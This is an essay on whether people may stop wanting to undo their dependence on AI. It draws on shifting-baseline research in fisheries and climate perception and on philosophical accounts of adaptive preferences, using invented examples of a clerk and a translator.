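# Adaptive preferences, shifting baselines and the will to undo dependence on AI

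## The claim that people may stop wanting to reverse their dependence on AI

A person or institution depends on AI when they have delegated work to AI systems and could take it back only with great difficulty, because skills, staff or alternatives are gone. Delegation means letting an AI system do a task or make a decision that would otherwise fall to a person. Plenty of delegation never turns into dependence. For example, someone who lets a chatbot plan a holiday can usually plan the next one herself.

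The claim is that as dependence on AI grows, people's standards may shift so that they treat each new level of reliance as normal. They could then see some or all of the harms and still not judge them bad enough to reverse the dependence. A society like this could keep every legal and technical means of doing so and never use them.

### The hope that slow harms leave time for correction

The claim is a reply to the common hope that if AI does its harm slowly, people will have time to put things right. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that catalogues arguments in debates about AI risk, includes the view that without a fast takeoff, meaning a sudden leap in what AI can do, society has time to observe, debate and respond to early signs. OpenAI gives a similar reason for releasing models in stages in *How we think about safety and alignment*, where it says it does so partly to "give society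 time to adapt to changes". In *AI progress and recommendations*, it writes that society "finds ways to co-evolve with the technology".

People can adapt to a problem by correcting it or by getting used to it. A town that floods can build a levee, or its residents can come to regard wet cellars as ordinary. Either way, the town looks calm from a distance, but only the levee corrects the problem.

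In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises accounts of gradual AI catastrophe on sociological grounds, for leaving out the feedback that would slow it down. He finds it implausible that societies would not reflect on their own condition, and he cites the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–1812 and the American screenwriters whose union demanded protective rules on AI in 2023. These examples are good evidence that people resist, but both groups had done the work before the new machines arrived and could compare working with and without them. The claim that people may stop wanting to reverse their dependence on AI is about what happens as fewer people can make that comparison, or care to. It is also narrower than the worry of Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, that AI may weaken voting, consumer choice and other means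 by which people keep control of their institutions.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Waiting becomes riskier if standards shift in the meantime, because by the time the evidence is available, the people reading it will have grown used to what it describes.

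### How widely people use AI in 2026

In the United States, 62% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) in the second quarter of 2026, up from 45% in the third quarter of 2024 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, 2026). Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026), which covers adults of all ages but only chatbots, reports lower use. In February 2026, 24% used a chatbot every day and 51% did not use one at all. In the European Union, Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that a third of people aged 16 to 74, and 64% of those aged 16 to 24, had used generative AI in the three months before they were surveyed in 2025.

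These figures measure use, which is a poor proxy for dependence. Bick and his co-authors count anyone who says they use generative AI, at work or outside it, as a user, but do not ask whether the person could stop. Use at work is also more limited than the headline number suggests. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column drawing on the same survey, calls adoption "widespread but shallow": in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of job tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who perform them. The column also reports that workers with at least six months' experience of generative AI apply it to more of their tasks, which is a reason to expect deeper use.

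Chatbots came into wide use only after late 2022, so nearly every working adult still remembers doing the job without one. For AI, the part of the claim about forgetting is therefore mostly a forecast. But people could already be adjusting their wants, since that does not require them to forget anything.

### Five steps from harm to correction

Five things have to happen for a slow harm to be corrected. A hypothetical insurance clerk wrote her own letters to customers until 2024 and has since let a chatbot draft them.

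1. **A loss occurs.** Her unaided skill, meaning how well she performs the task without the AI, declines. On an afternoon when the chatbot is down, a letter that used to take her twenty minutes takes an hour and comes out muddled.
2. **Someone notices it.** She comes across a letter she wrote in 2023 and sees the difference. Her supervisor might equally have seen it first.
3. **People judge it harmful.** She decides that the loss matters, because writing the letter was how she used to find the gaps in a customer's claim.
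4. **They want it reversed.** She is prepared to put up with some weeks of slow, awkward work to get the skill back.
5. **They are able to reverse it.** Her firm gives her the time, and her letters recover.

The fourth step, the will to undo, is readiness to accept the sacrifices involved in reducing a dependence. It is distinct from noticing the dependence or disliking it, and opinion surveys rarely measure it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about two-thirds of American adults think AI is advancing too quickly, and four in ten expect it to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. Those answers belong to the second and third steps. The survey did not ask respondents what they would give up to slow AI down, and people can hold a low opinion of a technology for decades while still using it every day.

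Researchers have some evidence on the early steps. For the first, *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which K. Bauer and colleagues let people use a machine-learning decision aid over repeated rounds, then withdrew it without warning. Participants increasingly followed the aid and became less likely to overrule it when it was wrong. After losing it, they performed significantly worse than a control group that had never had it. The aid made predictions and wrote no text, so the result applies to chatbots only by analogy, but it shows that a loss of this kind can develop within a single experiment.

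The evidence so far goes against a simple version of the claim, in which people do not notice their dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) studied how young adults perceive dependence on chatbots, and the dependent users in the study had noticed what was happening to them. They described their abilities wasting away. They knew they were capable but still felt lost without the chatbot, and some felt like impostors. Bystanders in the study also saw social skills as being at risk. If people like these fail to correct their dependence, the failure comes after they have noticed it.

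### Where shifting baselines and adaptive preferences come in

A baseline is the past or present state against which people judge whether things have become better or worse. Shifting baseline syndrome, a term from fisheries science, is the gradual change in what people accept as normal that occurs because each cohort measures change from the conditions it first knew. It affects the second and third steps. After two years, the clerk may compare this week's struggle with last month's and find nothing new in it. A colleague who joined in 2026 has never seen the office write a letter unaided, so she notices no loss. She will notice one if she is shown the letters from 2023, but they will not restore the earlier standard for what a clerk should be able to do. She may regard writing them as an older generation's impressive but unnecessary skill, much as people now regard doing long division in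 the head.

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that human values and norms are not fixed reference points for assessing AI, because the tools people use to make decisions shape those values and norms. This is hard to dispute, but it does not follow that values and norms change for the worse, or that people cannot recover the earlier standard if somebody kept a record of it.

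An adaptive preference is one that a person forms by adjusting to limited options, in a way that gives us reason to doubt that it reflects what is good for them. Philosophers developed the idea mainly to make sense of deprived people who report contentment. Adjusting preferences in this way affects the third and fourth steps. Suppose the clerk remembers 2023 well. Writing without AI has become slow and embarrassing, and her firm has cut the time it allows for each letter. She begins to say that letters were never the important part of the job, and later she stops wanting the skill back.

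The two mechanisms overlap at the third step, where people decide whether a loss is a harm, but they call for different remedies. If the clerk's baseline has shifted, accurate information about the past, such as old letters, test results or a colleague's memories, should help somewhat. If her preference has adapted, she may accept that information and still not mind the loss. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a database of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, describes the loss of agency through delegation as something that may leave people feeling disempowered or make them cognitively enfeebled. A clerk who has adapted could be enfeebled without feeling disempowered, so her feelings are not much of a guide to whether she has been harmed.

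She could also be right. Perhaps letters really were a tedious part of the job and she now spends the time on the phone with customers, which she does well. A person endorses a change if she still approves of it when she knows the alternatives, what was lost and how she came to approve. If the clerk reads her old letters, tries a month without the chatbot, learns that the firm's time limits nudged her towards it and still prefers to use it, she endorses the change and nothing needs correcting. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) similarly distinguishes satisfying a preference that a system has induced from the flourishing that goes with an informed, reflectively endorsed and revisable commitment.

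Without this distinction, the claim would be impossible to refute, because its defenders could dismiss every satisfied user as adapted. But the distinction is hard to apply. Bengio and colleagues argue that competence (understanding, planning and self-regulation) allows people to endorse their own reasons in an informed way. If delegation weakens the clerk's ability to weigh a case, it also weakens part of what she would use to decide whether delegating was a good idea. Bengio and colleagues add that observers find it difficult to tell short-term adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change in behaviour.

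### Three other reasons why a dependence persists

People may keep relying on AI for reasons other than shifting baselines or adaptive preferences. Usage figures cannot distinguish these reasons from the ones the claim describes, because people keep using AI in either case.

The simplest explanation for not wanting to reverse dependence is that the tool is better. In a theoretical paper, *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) use the term "rational delegation" for cases where a person prefers AI assistance because it is better at the task, and either could still do the work unaided or accurately sees what she has given up. They distinguish this from "preference inversion", an end state in which people also deny or discount the loss. For the clerk, rational delegation would mean that the chatbot's letters serve customers better than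 hers did and that she can say what she has given up. The sequence would then rightly stop at the third step. A gap between her account and the facts would count against this explanation, for instance if she rates her unaided letters as good as ever but a test shows they are worse.

In other cases, people cannot give up a technology on their own. Jedlička, summarising work on institutions, attributes lock-in more to coordination effects, sunk costs, organisational routines and governance arrangements than to technical superiority. His historical example is the railways of the United States, which had more than twenty incompatible track gauges before the Civil War and adopted one standard largely as a result of the Union's victory. A line that later went back to its old gauge would have cut itself off from its neighbours. The clerk is in a similar position if her colleagues clear forty letters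 a day with AI and the firm has made forty the target. She may very much want the old way back. In a collective trap of this kind, people keep using a product because others do, though they would prefer that nobody used it. The failure comes at the fifth step, while the will to undo the dependence is intact. To find out whether the clerk has that will, one has to ask whether she would like the whole office to stop, not whether she would stop by herself.

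People may also lose the ability to stop depending on AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how this can happen without any single bad decision, because each act of delegation looks rational in isolation but makes independent action slightly harder. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) turns the same idea into a mathematical model. It tracks over time a learner's skill, θ(t), which governs how well they can be expected to perform alone, and delegation, p(t), their tendency to rely on AI. Skill grows when learners practise and correct their errors, and it decays when they delegate. Delegation rises or falls depending on whether delegating or working alone gives the better result in the short run.

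The system has two stable states, one with high skill and little delegation and the other with low skill and much delegation. A saddle separates them. This is an unstable balance point from which a small push leads to one state or the other, so two learners who start out almost alike can end up far apart. AI help can also raise a learner's performance at first but leave it lower in the long run than it would have been without AI.

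The learner in this model has no values that could shift and only compares results, yet she still becomes dependent. Low skill and heavy delegation in the real world are therefore not, on their own, evidence that anyone's preferences have changed.

The skill itself is often not completely gone. Margondai and colleagues accept the long-established finding that people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but they argue that recovery still takes weeks or months, while a situation that calls for the skill may allow only minutes. The clerk could learn to write letters again, but not in time to send one that afternoon.

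One of these explanations can also lead to another. Adaptive preferences form when options are limited, and a collective trap or a lost skill limits options, so a clerk who at first keeps using the chatbot because she cannot stop may later no longer want to. Evidence from a single moment will often fit more than one explanation. The most informative case would be one that rules out all three rivals: the chatbot's letters are no better than the clerk's own used to be, the whole office would stop using it with her, and a paid month of practice would restore her skill. If she still declines to stop, her wants have changed, and the remaining question is whether she has adapted to the loss or endorses the change.

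## Fishers and weather: how the standard of what is normal moves

The idea that people's standards can decline along with their surroundings comes from *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), a one-page essay by the biologist Daniel Pauly. He had noticed that fisheries scientists tended to take the stocks they found at the start of their careers as the baseline for measuring every later change. When the next generation began work, the stocks were smaller, and the newcomers took these smaller stocks as their own baseline. Each generation could measure the losses of its own time correctly and still miss the total. As a result, Pauly argued, scientists underestimated the damage from overfishing and set recovery targets too low.

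Most evidence of earlier abundance was anecdotal, and fisheries science had no method for using anecdotes. Pauly gave the example of a colleague's grandfather, who fished in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, in the 1920s and complained about the bluefin tuna that kept getting tangled in his mackerel nets. A scientist who started work there fifty years later, when the tuna had gone, would have had no reason to think their absence was unusual.

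Public bodies can make the same mistake. Whitehead and Hare (2025), in *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions*, give the example of the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea. In 2012 the British government's conservation advisers based their restoration objectives for it on data no more than ten years old, although historical records show vast changes since the early nineteenth century. The objectives left out the fish communities. A firm would make the same mistake with AI if it judged each year's new clerks against the previous year's, who had already trained with a chatbot.

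### Three generations of fishers in the Gulf of California

Pauly supported his argument with stories, and Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues published the first quantitative test of it in 2005. They surveyed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years, and asked which species and fishing sites had once been plentiful and no longer were. Old fishers named five times as many species and four times as many sites as young fishers did. On their best days, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large predatory fish, as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realised that large species had ever been common, even though people who had caught them were still alive. *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* describes later interviews in that part of the gulf,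 in which older fishers also tended to perceive a greater decline since 1970.

Some of this gap is unavoidable. A fisher of 25 cannot have watched a species disappear in the 1960s, and his list is shorter partly because he has spent fewer years at sea. His baseline has shifted only if he also never learned from others what the fishery used to be like. *Shifted baselines and the policy placebo effect in conservation* (Lovell, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) cites research on the Caribbean islands of Curaçao and Bonaire which found that fishers' baselines had not shifted, because their communities had passed down stories of plentiful catches. Scuba divers on the same reefs had not heard the stories and thought the reefs and fish were healthier than they were.

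### Generational and personal amnesia

In *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009), Papworth and colleagues distinguished two ways knowledge of an earlier state can disappear. In generational amnesia, younger people never acquire it. In personal amnesia, people who lived through the earlier state forget it and come to believe that things were always as they are now. The clerk who joined the insurance office in 2026 may have generational amnesia. Her older colleague would have personal amnesia if she came to believe that writing a letter unaided had always taken her an hour.

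Papworth and colleagues set conditions for showing that generational or personal amnesia has occurred. The environment must have changed, and the changes people perceive must be consistent with biological data. If perceptions then differ by age or experience, generational amnesia may be the cause. To show personal amnesia, researchers need to find people who experienced the earlier conditions but now describe them as the same as today's.

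The conditions guard against other explanations for a gap between younger and older people. Older people may exaggerate, in which case younger people have the more accurate picture. Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, call such a false recollection a memory illusion and distinguish it from change blindness, in which people fail to detect a change at all. Only an independent record of past conditions can show which of these has happened.

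Much can disappear even when nobody forgets anything. In an invented example, a bay holds 1,000 tonnes of cod when the first cohort of fishers starts work. Over each cohort's career, the bay loses 20% of the cod it held when that cohort started.

| Cohort | Cod at the start of its career | Cod at the end | Loss the cohort sees | Loss since the first cohort began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 tonnes | 800 tonnes | 20% | 20% |
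| Second | 800 tonnes | 640 tonnes | 20% | 36% |
| Third | 640 tonnes | 512 tonnes | 20% | about 49% |

If each cohort loses a fraction r of the stock it starts with, (1 − r)ⁿ of the original stock remains after n cohorts. After three cohorts that each lose a fifth, 0.8³, or 51.2%, remains, so nearly half the cod have gone though no cohort saw more than a fifth go. Suppose the fishers would accept a costly closure of the bay once they saw a quarter of the cod disappear. None of the three cohorts sees a loss that large. If the harbour office had kept a log of the stock since the beginning, the second cohort would have seen that more than a quarter of the cod had gone.

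The fishers in this example care about cod as much at the end as at the beginning, and they apply the same rule throughout. Only their information differs, so none of them has an adaptive preference.

### How common the pattern is

Researchers have since looked for the same age difference in many places. In *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, Soga and Gaston (2024) collected 73 studies from 30 countries, with 77 measures of how people of different ages perceived the state of their environment or changes in it. Of the 64 measures that showed a clear age difference, older people held the higher baseline in 55 (86%) and younger people in nine. The pattern was strongest for fish and other depleted natural resources (22 of 23 clear results) and weaker for climate (24 of 31).

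The direction is consistent, but the method doesn't show how large the differences are. The studies varied too much for Soga and Gaston to pool their results, so they used vote counting, in which each measure counted once for whichever age group had the higher baseline, regardless of the size or statistical significance of the difference. The differences appear to vary a great deal. In one Alaskan study, the share of people who perceived worsening water quality and supply was more than 70% lower in the younger generations than in the older ones, while other studies found almost no difference. The studies averaged 2.0 on a quality scale from 0 to 5. About 80% of the measures came from farmers, fishers and others who work directly with natural resources, and they may notice more than most people do.

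Every study questioned people of different ages at a single time, so a gap between young and old might mean that the population's baseline is falling, or it might be a stable difference between age groups. Many of the studies asked only how much change people had perceived, and older people are likely to report more because they have had longer to see it. Soga and Gaston add that studies of fishers that found no age effect may have gone unpublished. But they doubt that memory illusions explain much of the pattern, because nearly all the studies took place where the environment really was deteriorating.

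Baselines can also mislead people when conditions improve. Gao and colleagues studied a new district of Harbin, in north-eastern China, where the river held 79 species of fish in the 1970s, 34 in 2000 and 64 in 2020, after a clean-up and restocking. A resident who knew only the river of 2000 would think 64 was plenty, even though it is 15 fewer species than in the 1970s. The researchers interviewed 42 residents, surveyed 1,018 more online and compared their answers with official records. In most cases, contact with nature did not give people an accurate picture of what had changed. People who engaged more deeply, for example by taking an interest in local nature or making longer visits, tended to be more accurate. If the same holds for work, a clerk who handles letters every day may know less about how letter-writing has changed than one who takes an interest in it.

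### Whether the will to restore falls too

Soga and Gaston left out studies that measured only people's support for environmental action, or their willingness to take it, because they did not want to confuse what people perceive with how much they care. Their result is therefore about perception and gives no direct evidence that people with lower baselines are less willing to put things right, though Soga and Gaston think this likely and call for research on it.

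For *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (2020), Jones, Turvey and colleagues questioned 330 people about ten British bird species and compared their answers with long-term counts. Older people's answers matched the counts better than younger people's. For three declining species, older people were also more likely to see a greater need for conservation. This links a lower baseline to a weaker judgment that something is wrong, but Jones and colleagues did not ask what anyone would give up to help the birds.

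In *Shifted Baselines Reduce Willingness to Pay for Conservation* (2018), McClenachan, Matsuura and colleagues asked 422 residents of Okinawa, Japan, how the island's coral reefs had changed over the previous ten years. The residents then chose repeatedly between possible futures for the coast, some with a protected area and a monthly charge and one with neither. From these choices, the researchers estimated that residents who had perceived a decline in the reefs would pay $256.80 a year for a protected area that brought more coral and fish and less building on the shore, while the rest would pay $102.50.

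The payments were hypothetical, but asking what people would pay for restoration comes close to measuring the will to undo. Even the residents who had seen no decline were willing to pay something. The cause of the gap between the groups is less certain, because people who already love the reefs may both watch them more closely and be more willing to pay for them. Most of the gap came from valuing the existence of a protected area more highly, rather than its specific benefits, which fits that explanation. The study also covered only ten years of memory and did not compare generations.

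Giving people information about the past avoids part of this difficulty, because it no longer matters who was paying attention. Hanley, Ready and colleagues (2009), in *The impacts of knowledge of the past on preferences*, asked about woodland in two British national parks, the Lake District and the Trossachs. People who learned that the landscape, or the way people saw it, had changed over time were more likely to favour changing it again. Knowing that a landscape has always been changing may make any change seem more acceptable, so these people did not necessarily want the old landscape back.

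Other results count against the idea that standards must fall over time. Jones, Turvey and Papworth (2021), in *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome*, interviewed 44 professionals and volunteers in England who manage or monitor birds or set targets for them. Experience made no significant difference to the current numbers, past maximums or targets they gave for six species. The effects were so small that a larger study would probably have found nothing of practical importance. People in such work can usually consult long-term counts, which may be why newcomers and veterans set similar targets.

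People can also want something back that nobody alive has known. Lynx died out in Britain around 800 years ago. The Wildlife Trusts, a group of conservation charities that hopes to reintroduce them in Northumberland, report that 72% of questionnaire respondents in the proposed area support the plan. ARK (2025), a social research centre in Northern Ireland, warns that the sample was not representative and that the people behind the survey favour reintroduction. Earlier British surveys found between 36% and 52% support for the return of lynx or wolves. Even at the lowest figure, a large minority supported restoring an animal for which every living person has generational amnesia.

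Age does not simply predict these attitudes. YouGov's *Bears, bison and beavers* reports that British adults of all generations are similarly supportive of rewilding in principle, though older people are less keen on dangerous animals. ARK found lower support among children. Newswav's *Young people more fearful of bringing back wild wolves, survey finds* reports that 32% of 10- and 11-year-olds and 35% of 16-year-olds wanted lynx back. The most common answer was to neither agree nor disagree. No age group remembers living with these animals, so memory cannot explain the differences between groups. Fear of the animals seems a better explanation.

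Whitehead and Hare argue that opinion about large predators divides when people have long lived without them. In Scotland, some imagine lynx and wolves as saviours of the landscape and others see them as a mortal threat to farming. The argument is based on academic literature, popular media and policy documents rather than a survey, but they cite a comparison from Spain that supports it. Where wolves had died out and returned, people tended to prioritise either the wolves or traditional land use. Residents of areas that wolves had never left, including shepherds, were commonly pragmatic and wanted to share the burdens and benefits fairly.

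Absence can also make reversal harder in practice. Whitehead and Hare report that each wolf in Norway, where livestock range with little supervision, kills about 34 farm animals a year, compared with 0.85 in Sweden, where farmers take more precautions. Scottish sheep farmers have not needed such precautions for centuries. They could know everything about the country's lost wolves and still reasonably object that they no longer have the fences, labour or know-how to live with them. An office that has run on AI for a generation could be in the same position.

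### How quickly unusual weather stops being news

The standard for normal weather appears to move within a few years, whereas generations of fishers are decades apart. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, sent between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the posts about weather in each county each week and related the count to that week's temperature, the normal temperature for the place and season in 1981–1990, and the county's temperatures over the previous 15 years. Because some counties had recently had a run of unusual weather and others had not, comparing them shows whether repeated exposure changes what people remark on.

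It does. People posted more about cold weather when it was colder than usual for the place and season, but after more than five years of the same unusual cold they no longer did. Remarks about unusual heat in humid places faded faster still, although the estimate is less precise. From the cold-weather results, Moore and colleagues worked out the baseline that people seemed to be using. If T(y) is the temperature in year y, the baseline is a weighted average of earlier years:

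B(y) = w₂T(y − 2) + w₃T(y − 3) + … + w₈T(y − 8)

The weights, w₂ to w₈, add up to 1. Each reflects how much exposure to a temperature that many years ago reduces people's response to it now, and exposure two to four years ago matters most.

Steady warming always looks small against a baseline like this. If a place warms by 0.05°C every year and the weights centre on four years ago, the present is always 0.2°C warmer than the baseline, whether the total warming has reached 1°C or 4°C. Moore and colleagues applied their own weights to climate projections for a future with very high emissions and found that 26% of years in this century would, on average, still seem cooler than people expected.

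Moore and colleagues tested whether people stop remarking on a temperature because it no longer bothers them, perhaps because they have bought air conditioning or warmer coats. They measured how positive or negative the wording was in posts that did not mention the weather. Unusual cold in cold weather made the wording more negative, as did unusual heat in hot and humid weather. The effect on mood was still there after five to ten years of continuous exposure, long after people had stopped commenting on such temperatures.

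So people can stop mentioning a harm that still makes them unhappy. If the insurance clerks no longer complain about feeling helpless when the chatbot is down, they may have come to terms with it, or they may just no longer think it worth mentioning. Their silence would not show that they endorse the situation or that their preferences have adapted to it, since someone whose preferences had fully adapted to the heat should mind it less.

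Moore and colleagues' results do not establish personal amnesia, because a person may remember the cold winters of her childhood and still not post about a mild one. The results also cover only average temperatures, and people may find it harder to get used to floods, fires and storms. In a preliminary analysis, Moore and colleagues found that belief in climate change was related to how unusual a county's recent temperatures were relative to the shifting baseline, but they say that connecting this to support for climate policy needs further work.

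### Making gradual change visible

If people miss a change because each year looks much like the one before, it may help to record something that either happens or does not. Researchers got the idea for a test of this partly from Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, their own account, reports that a student named Grace Liu talked to long-term residents, searched newspaper archives and found that skating on the lake had declined sharply over the past century. Residents felt this as a loss. In a town without dramatic floods or fires, the missing ice was a sign of warming that people could recognise.

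Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 799 people for *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*. Some saw a graph of a fictional town's average winter temperatures, and others saw a graph of whether its lake had frozen each winter. The two graphs showed equivalent trends. People who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change on the town 0.40 standard deviations higher, a modest but clear difference. SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* gives the average ratings as 7.5 out of 10 for the lake graph and 6.6 for the temperature graph, with a similar gap when the researchers used records from real lakes. People who saw the lake graph even thought the temperature had risen more, though their graph did not show temperatures.

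Follow-up experiments with 398 people suggest why. Of those who saw the lake graph, 73% thought the pattern had changed noticeably at some point, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The lake group also agreed more closely on when it had changed. Liu and colleagues call this an "illusion" of sudden shifts, since the trend was gradual. The graph makes an accurate record more striking by giving a partly false impression of how the change happened. Liu and colleagues measured only how serious people thought the change was, and they leave it to later research to test whether such displays lead anyone to act.

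An office could keep a similar record of its dependence on AI by switching the chatbot off for one day each month and noting whether the clerks finished the day's letters. New clerks could then see that the staff had once been able to finish without it. The office would also need to record times and error counts, because clerks can grow slower for years before they first fail to finish, just as a lake can lose half the thickness of its ice and still count as frozen.

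## Deprived people who report contentment: telling adaptation from endorsement

The young fishers in the Gulf of California still wanted fish, but they did not know how many there had once been. Philosophers who write about adaptive preferences study people who may know exactly what they lack and have stopped wanting it. Their stock example is the fable of the fox and the grapes. In La Fontaine's version, a starving fox sees ripe grapes high on a trellis, cannot reach them and declares them too green. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983, reissued 2016) used the fox as a model of how wants can shrink to fit what is available.

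Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, criticized the kind of utilitarianism that judges a social arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing under an arrangement that keeps him from the grapes, because he thinks they are sour anyway. But he thinks so only because he cannot have them, so his opinion is a poor defence of the arrangement. The difficulty grows the more people adapt. Elster pointed out that if wants adjusted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, and a government trying to satisfy people's wants would have no basis for choosing between policies.

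The economist Amartya Sen found the same difficulty in studying poverty. He observed that people who have very little often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to hope only for what they can expect to get. One of his examples is a health survey done near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only about one widow in forty did, although widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal. The widows may have felt well by the low standard they had learned to apply to themselves. Or they may have felt ill and seen no point in saying so, like the Twitter users who stopped remarking on unusual cold even though it still made them unhappy.

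In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2001) describes women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who were malnourished and had no clean water, and who had apparently never protested. After a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they became much more discontented and petitioned the local authorities for water, electricity and a health visitor. In Nussbaum's reading, the programme challenged entrenched preferences. But the women may always have preferred clean water and not known that they could ask for it. In that case they needed information, as the young fishers did, and their preferences had never adapted. The protests fit both readings. An interviewer could have told the readings apart before the programme began by asking the women whether they would use a free tap if somebody installed one.

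All of these people were badly deprived, but most delegation to AI involves no such deprivation. An invented example of a translator shows how the philosophers' tests work in a milder case. For fifteen years she translated Portuguese novels into English, drafting every sentence herself. In 2024 her agency cut its rate per word and began sending her machine drafts to correct, so she could no longer make a living by drafting. She complained for about a year. Now she says that she prefers the new arrangement and that drafting was always the dull part. She has not drafted a page unaided since the change.

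### How she came by the preference

Elster judged a preference by its cause, and called it adaptive if it came from an unconscious process that spares the person the frustration of wanting what she cannot have. He distinguished this from character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what is within reach, as the Stoics recommended. He also distinguished it from learning, in which people try things and find out what they like.

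The translator's remark about drafting sounds like sour grapes. Elster thought that people who adapt unconsciously tend to devalue the option they can't have, whereas character planners tend to see more value in the one they have. The timing is suspicious too, because she came to dislike drafting after the pay cut, during a period when she did none. Neither clue is decisive, and she cannot settle the question herself, because she would not be aware of adapting.

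Conscious resignation passes this test. A girl whose family keeps her out of school may deliberately stop wanting an education because wanting it hurts. She has planned her own character, so her preference is not defective on Elster's account, but it would still be a terrible reason for keeping her out of school.

Elster left it somewhat unclear why an unconscious cause should count against a preference. Ben Colburn, a philosopher of autonomy, answers that people have not decided for themselves on a preference if they cannot know why they have it. *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (Colburn 2015) holds that a preference is authentic unless its true explanation is necessarily hidden from the person who has it. Someone who likes rain because she grew up in Bergen can learn this and still like rain. But the fox cannot think "I find these grapes sour only because I can't reach them"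 and still find them sour, so the explanation is necessarily hidden from him.

A friend could try this on the translator by suggesting that she lost interest in drafting because it stopped paying. If she agrees and still does not miss it, the cause is not hidden from her and she passes. If she angrily rejects the suggestion, her reaction is weaker evidence than it may seem, because people also reject false explanations.

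Colburn's test has trouble with overt oppression. The girl who gave up on school knows exactly why she did, so her preference counts as authentic. The test may also be wrong to treat covert causes as a defect. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, argues that Colburn fails to establish that anything is wrong with preferences formed this way. A boy might take up chess without realising that he is avoiding the football team that rejected him, and then love chess for fifty years. It is hard to say what is wrong with his love of it.

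John Christman, another philosopher of autonomy, holds that a preference is a person's own if she would not reject it on learning how she came to have it, provided that nothing has impaired her ability to reflect. To apply this test to the translator, someone could show her her emails from the year of the pay cut, in which she called the machine drafts an insult to the authors. Her preference fails the test if she is dismayed at how she has changed, and passes if she laughs and says she was being precious.

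This spares outsiders from judging her life for her, but people also pass the test when their upbringing has shaped their reflection as well as their wants. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, gives an example in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026). You offer a guest an ornament because you always want other people to have what they want. You endorse this preference on reflection, but you have it because your family punished you as a child whenever you sought something for yourself. Pettigrew thinks the guest would still do some wrong by accepting. Christman could reply that such a childhood impairs reflection, but then an outsider has to decide whose reflection is impaired, which removes much of the test's appeal.

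Pettigrew proposes that the mechanism matters, particularly whether it leaves people the room and the resources to make up their own minds. Someone who adopts the preferences their family demands, so as never to slip up and be punished, has little room. Someone raised in a society where every film, lesson and conversation equates a person's worth with productive work has the room to think otherwise but few resources for doing so. Pettigrew contrasts both with Holt, who never wanted children and has one only under unjust pressure from a partner and from society. Looking after the child changes how Holt sees the work of a parent. Imaginative play, which once seemed dull and repetitive, comes to seem a way of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew regards that consent as fully effective, because the new preference came from paying attention to parenting itself.

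This test distinguishes between the translator's preferences better than the other tests do. She attends to machine drafts all day, and may have discovered a real pleasure in finding a wrong register or a lost joke. Her liking for correction could therefore have the same standing as Holt's love of parenthood, but her low opinion of drafting could not, because she has paid no attention to drafting for two years. A month of drafting would either give her better grounds for that opinion or change it.

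People who adapt may also change what they mean by their own words. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues that the error in some adaptive preferences is that people alter the content of the reasons behind the new preference. The translator might say, truthfully as far as she can tell, that she has only ever cared about good translation. But in 2022 she meant a translation in which the reader can hear the author, and now she means one that has no mistakes and arrives on time. To check, her agency could give her unlabelled pages from both periods and ask her to mark them by her own 2022 notes on what makes a translation good. If the old pages score much higher and this surprises her, she has changed her standard without noticing. If it does not surprise her, she may have changed it deliberately, which people are entitled to do.

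### What the preference costs her

Nussbaum holds that a preference is a bad basis for policy if it would deny people the central capabilities on her list, however the preference was formed. These are the things a person must be able to do or be to live a decent life, and they include being healthy, using one's imagination and thought, and having some control over one's surroundings. She needs such a standard because, she writes, many people over the ages have preferred not to grant women much of what is on the list. Critics object that she never says clearly what makes a preference adaptive and relies instead on examples that readers will recognise.

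Serene Khader, a philosopher who works on development and feminism, gives a fuller definition. A preference is adaptive in the troubling sense if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that hinder flourishing, and she would probably give it up after thinking it over in better conditions. The last part is a prediction, which an aid agency can test by improving the conditions and seeing whether the preference changes.

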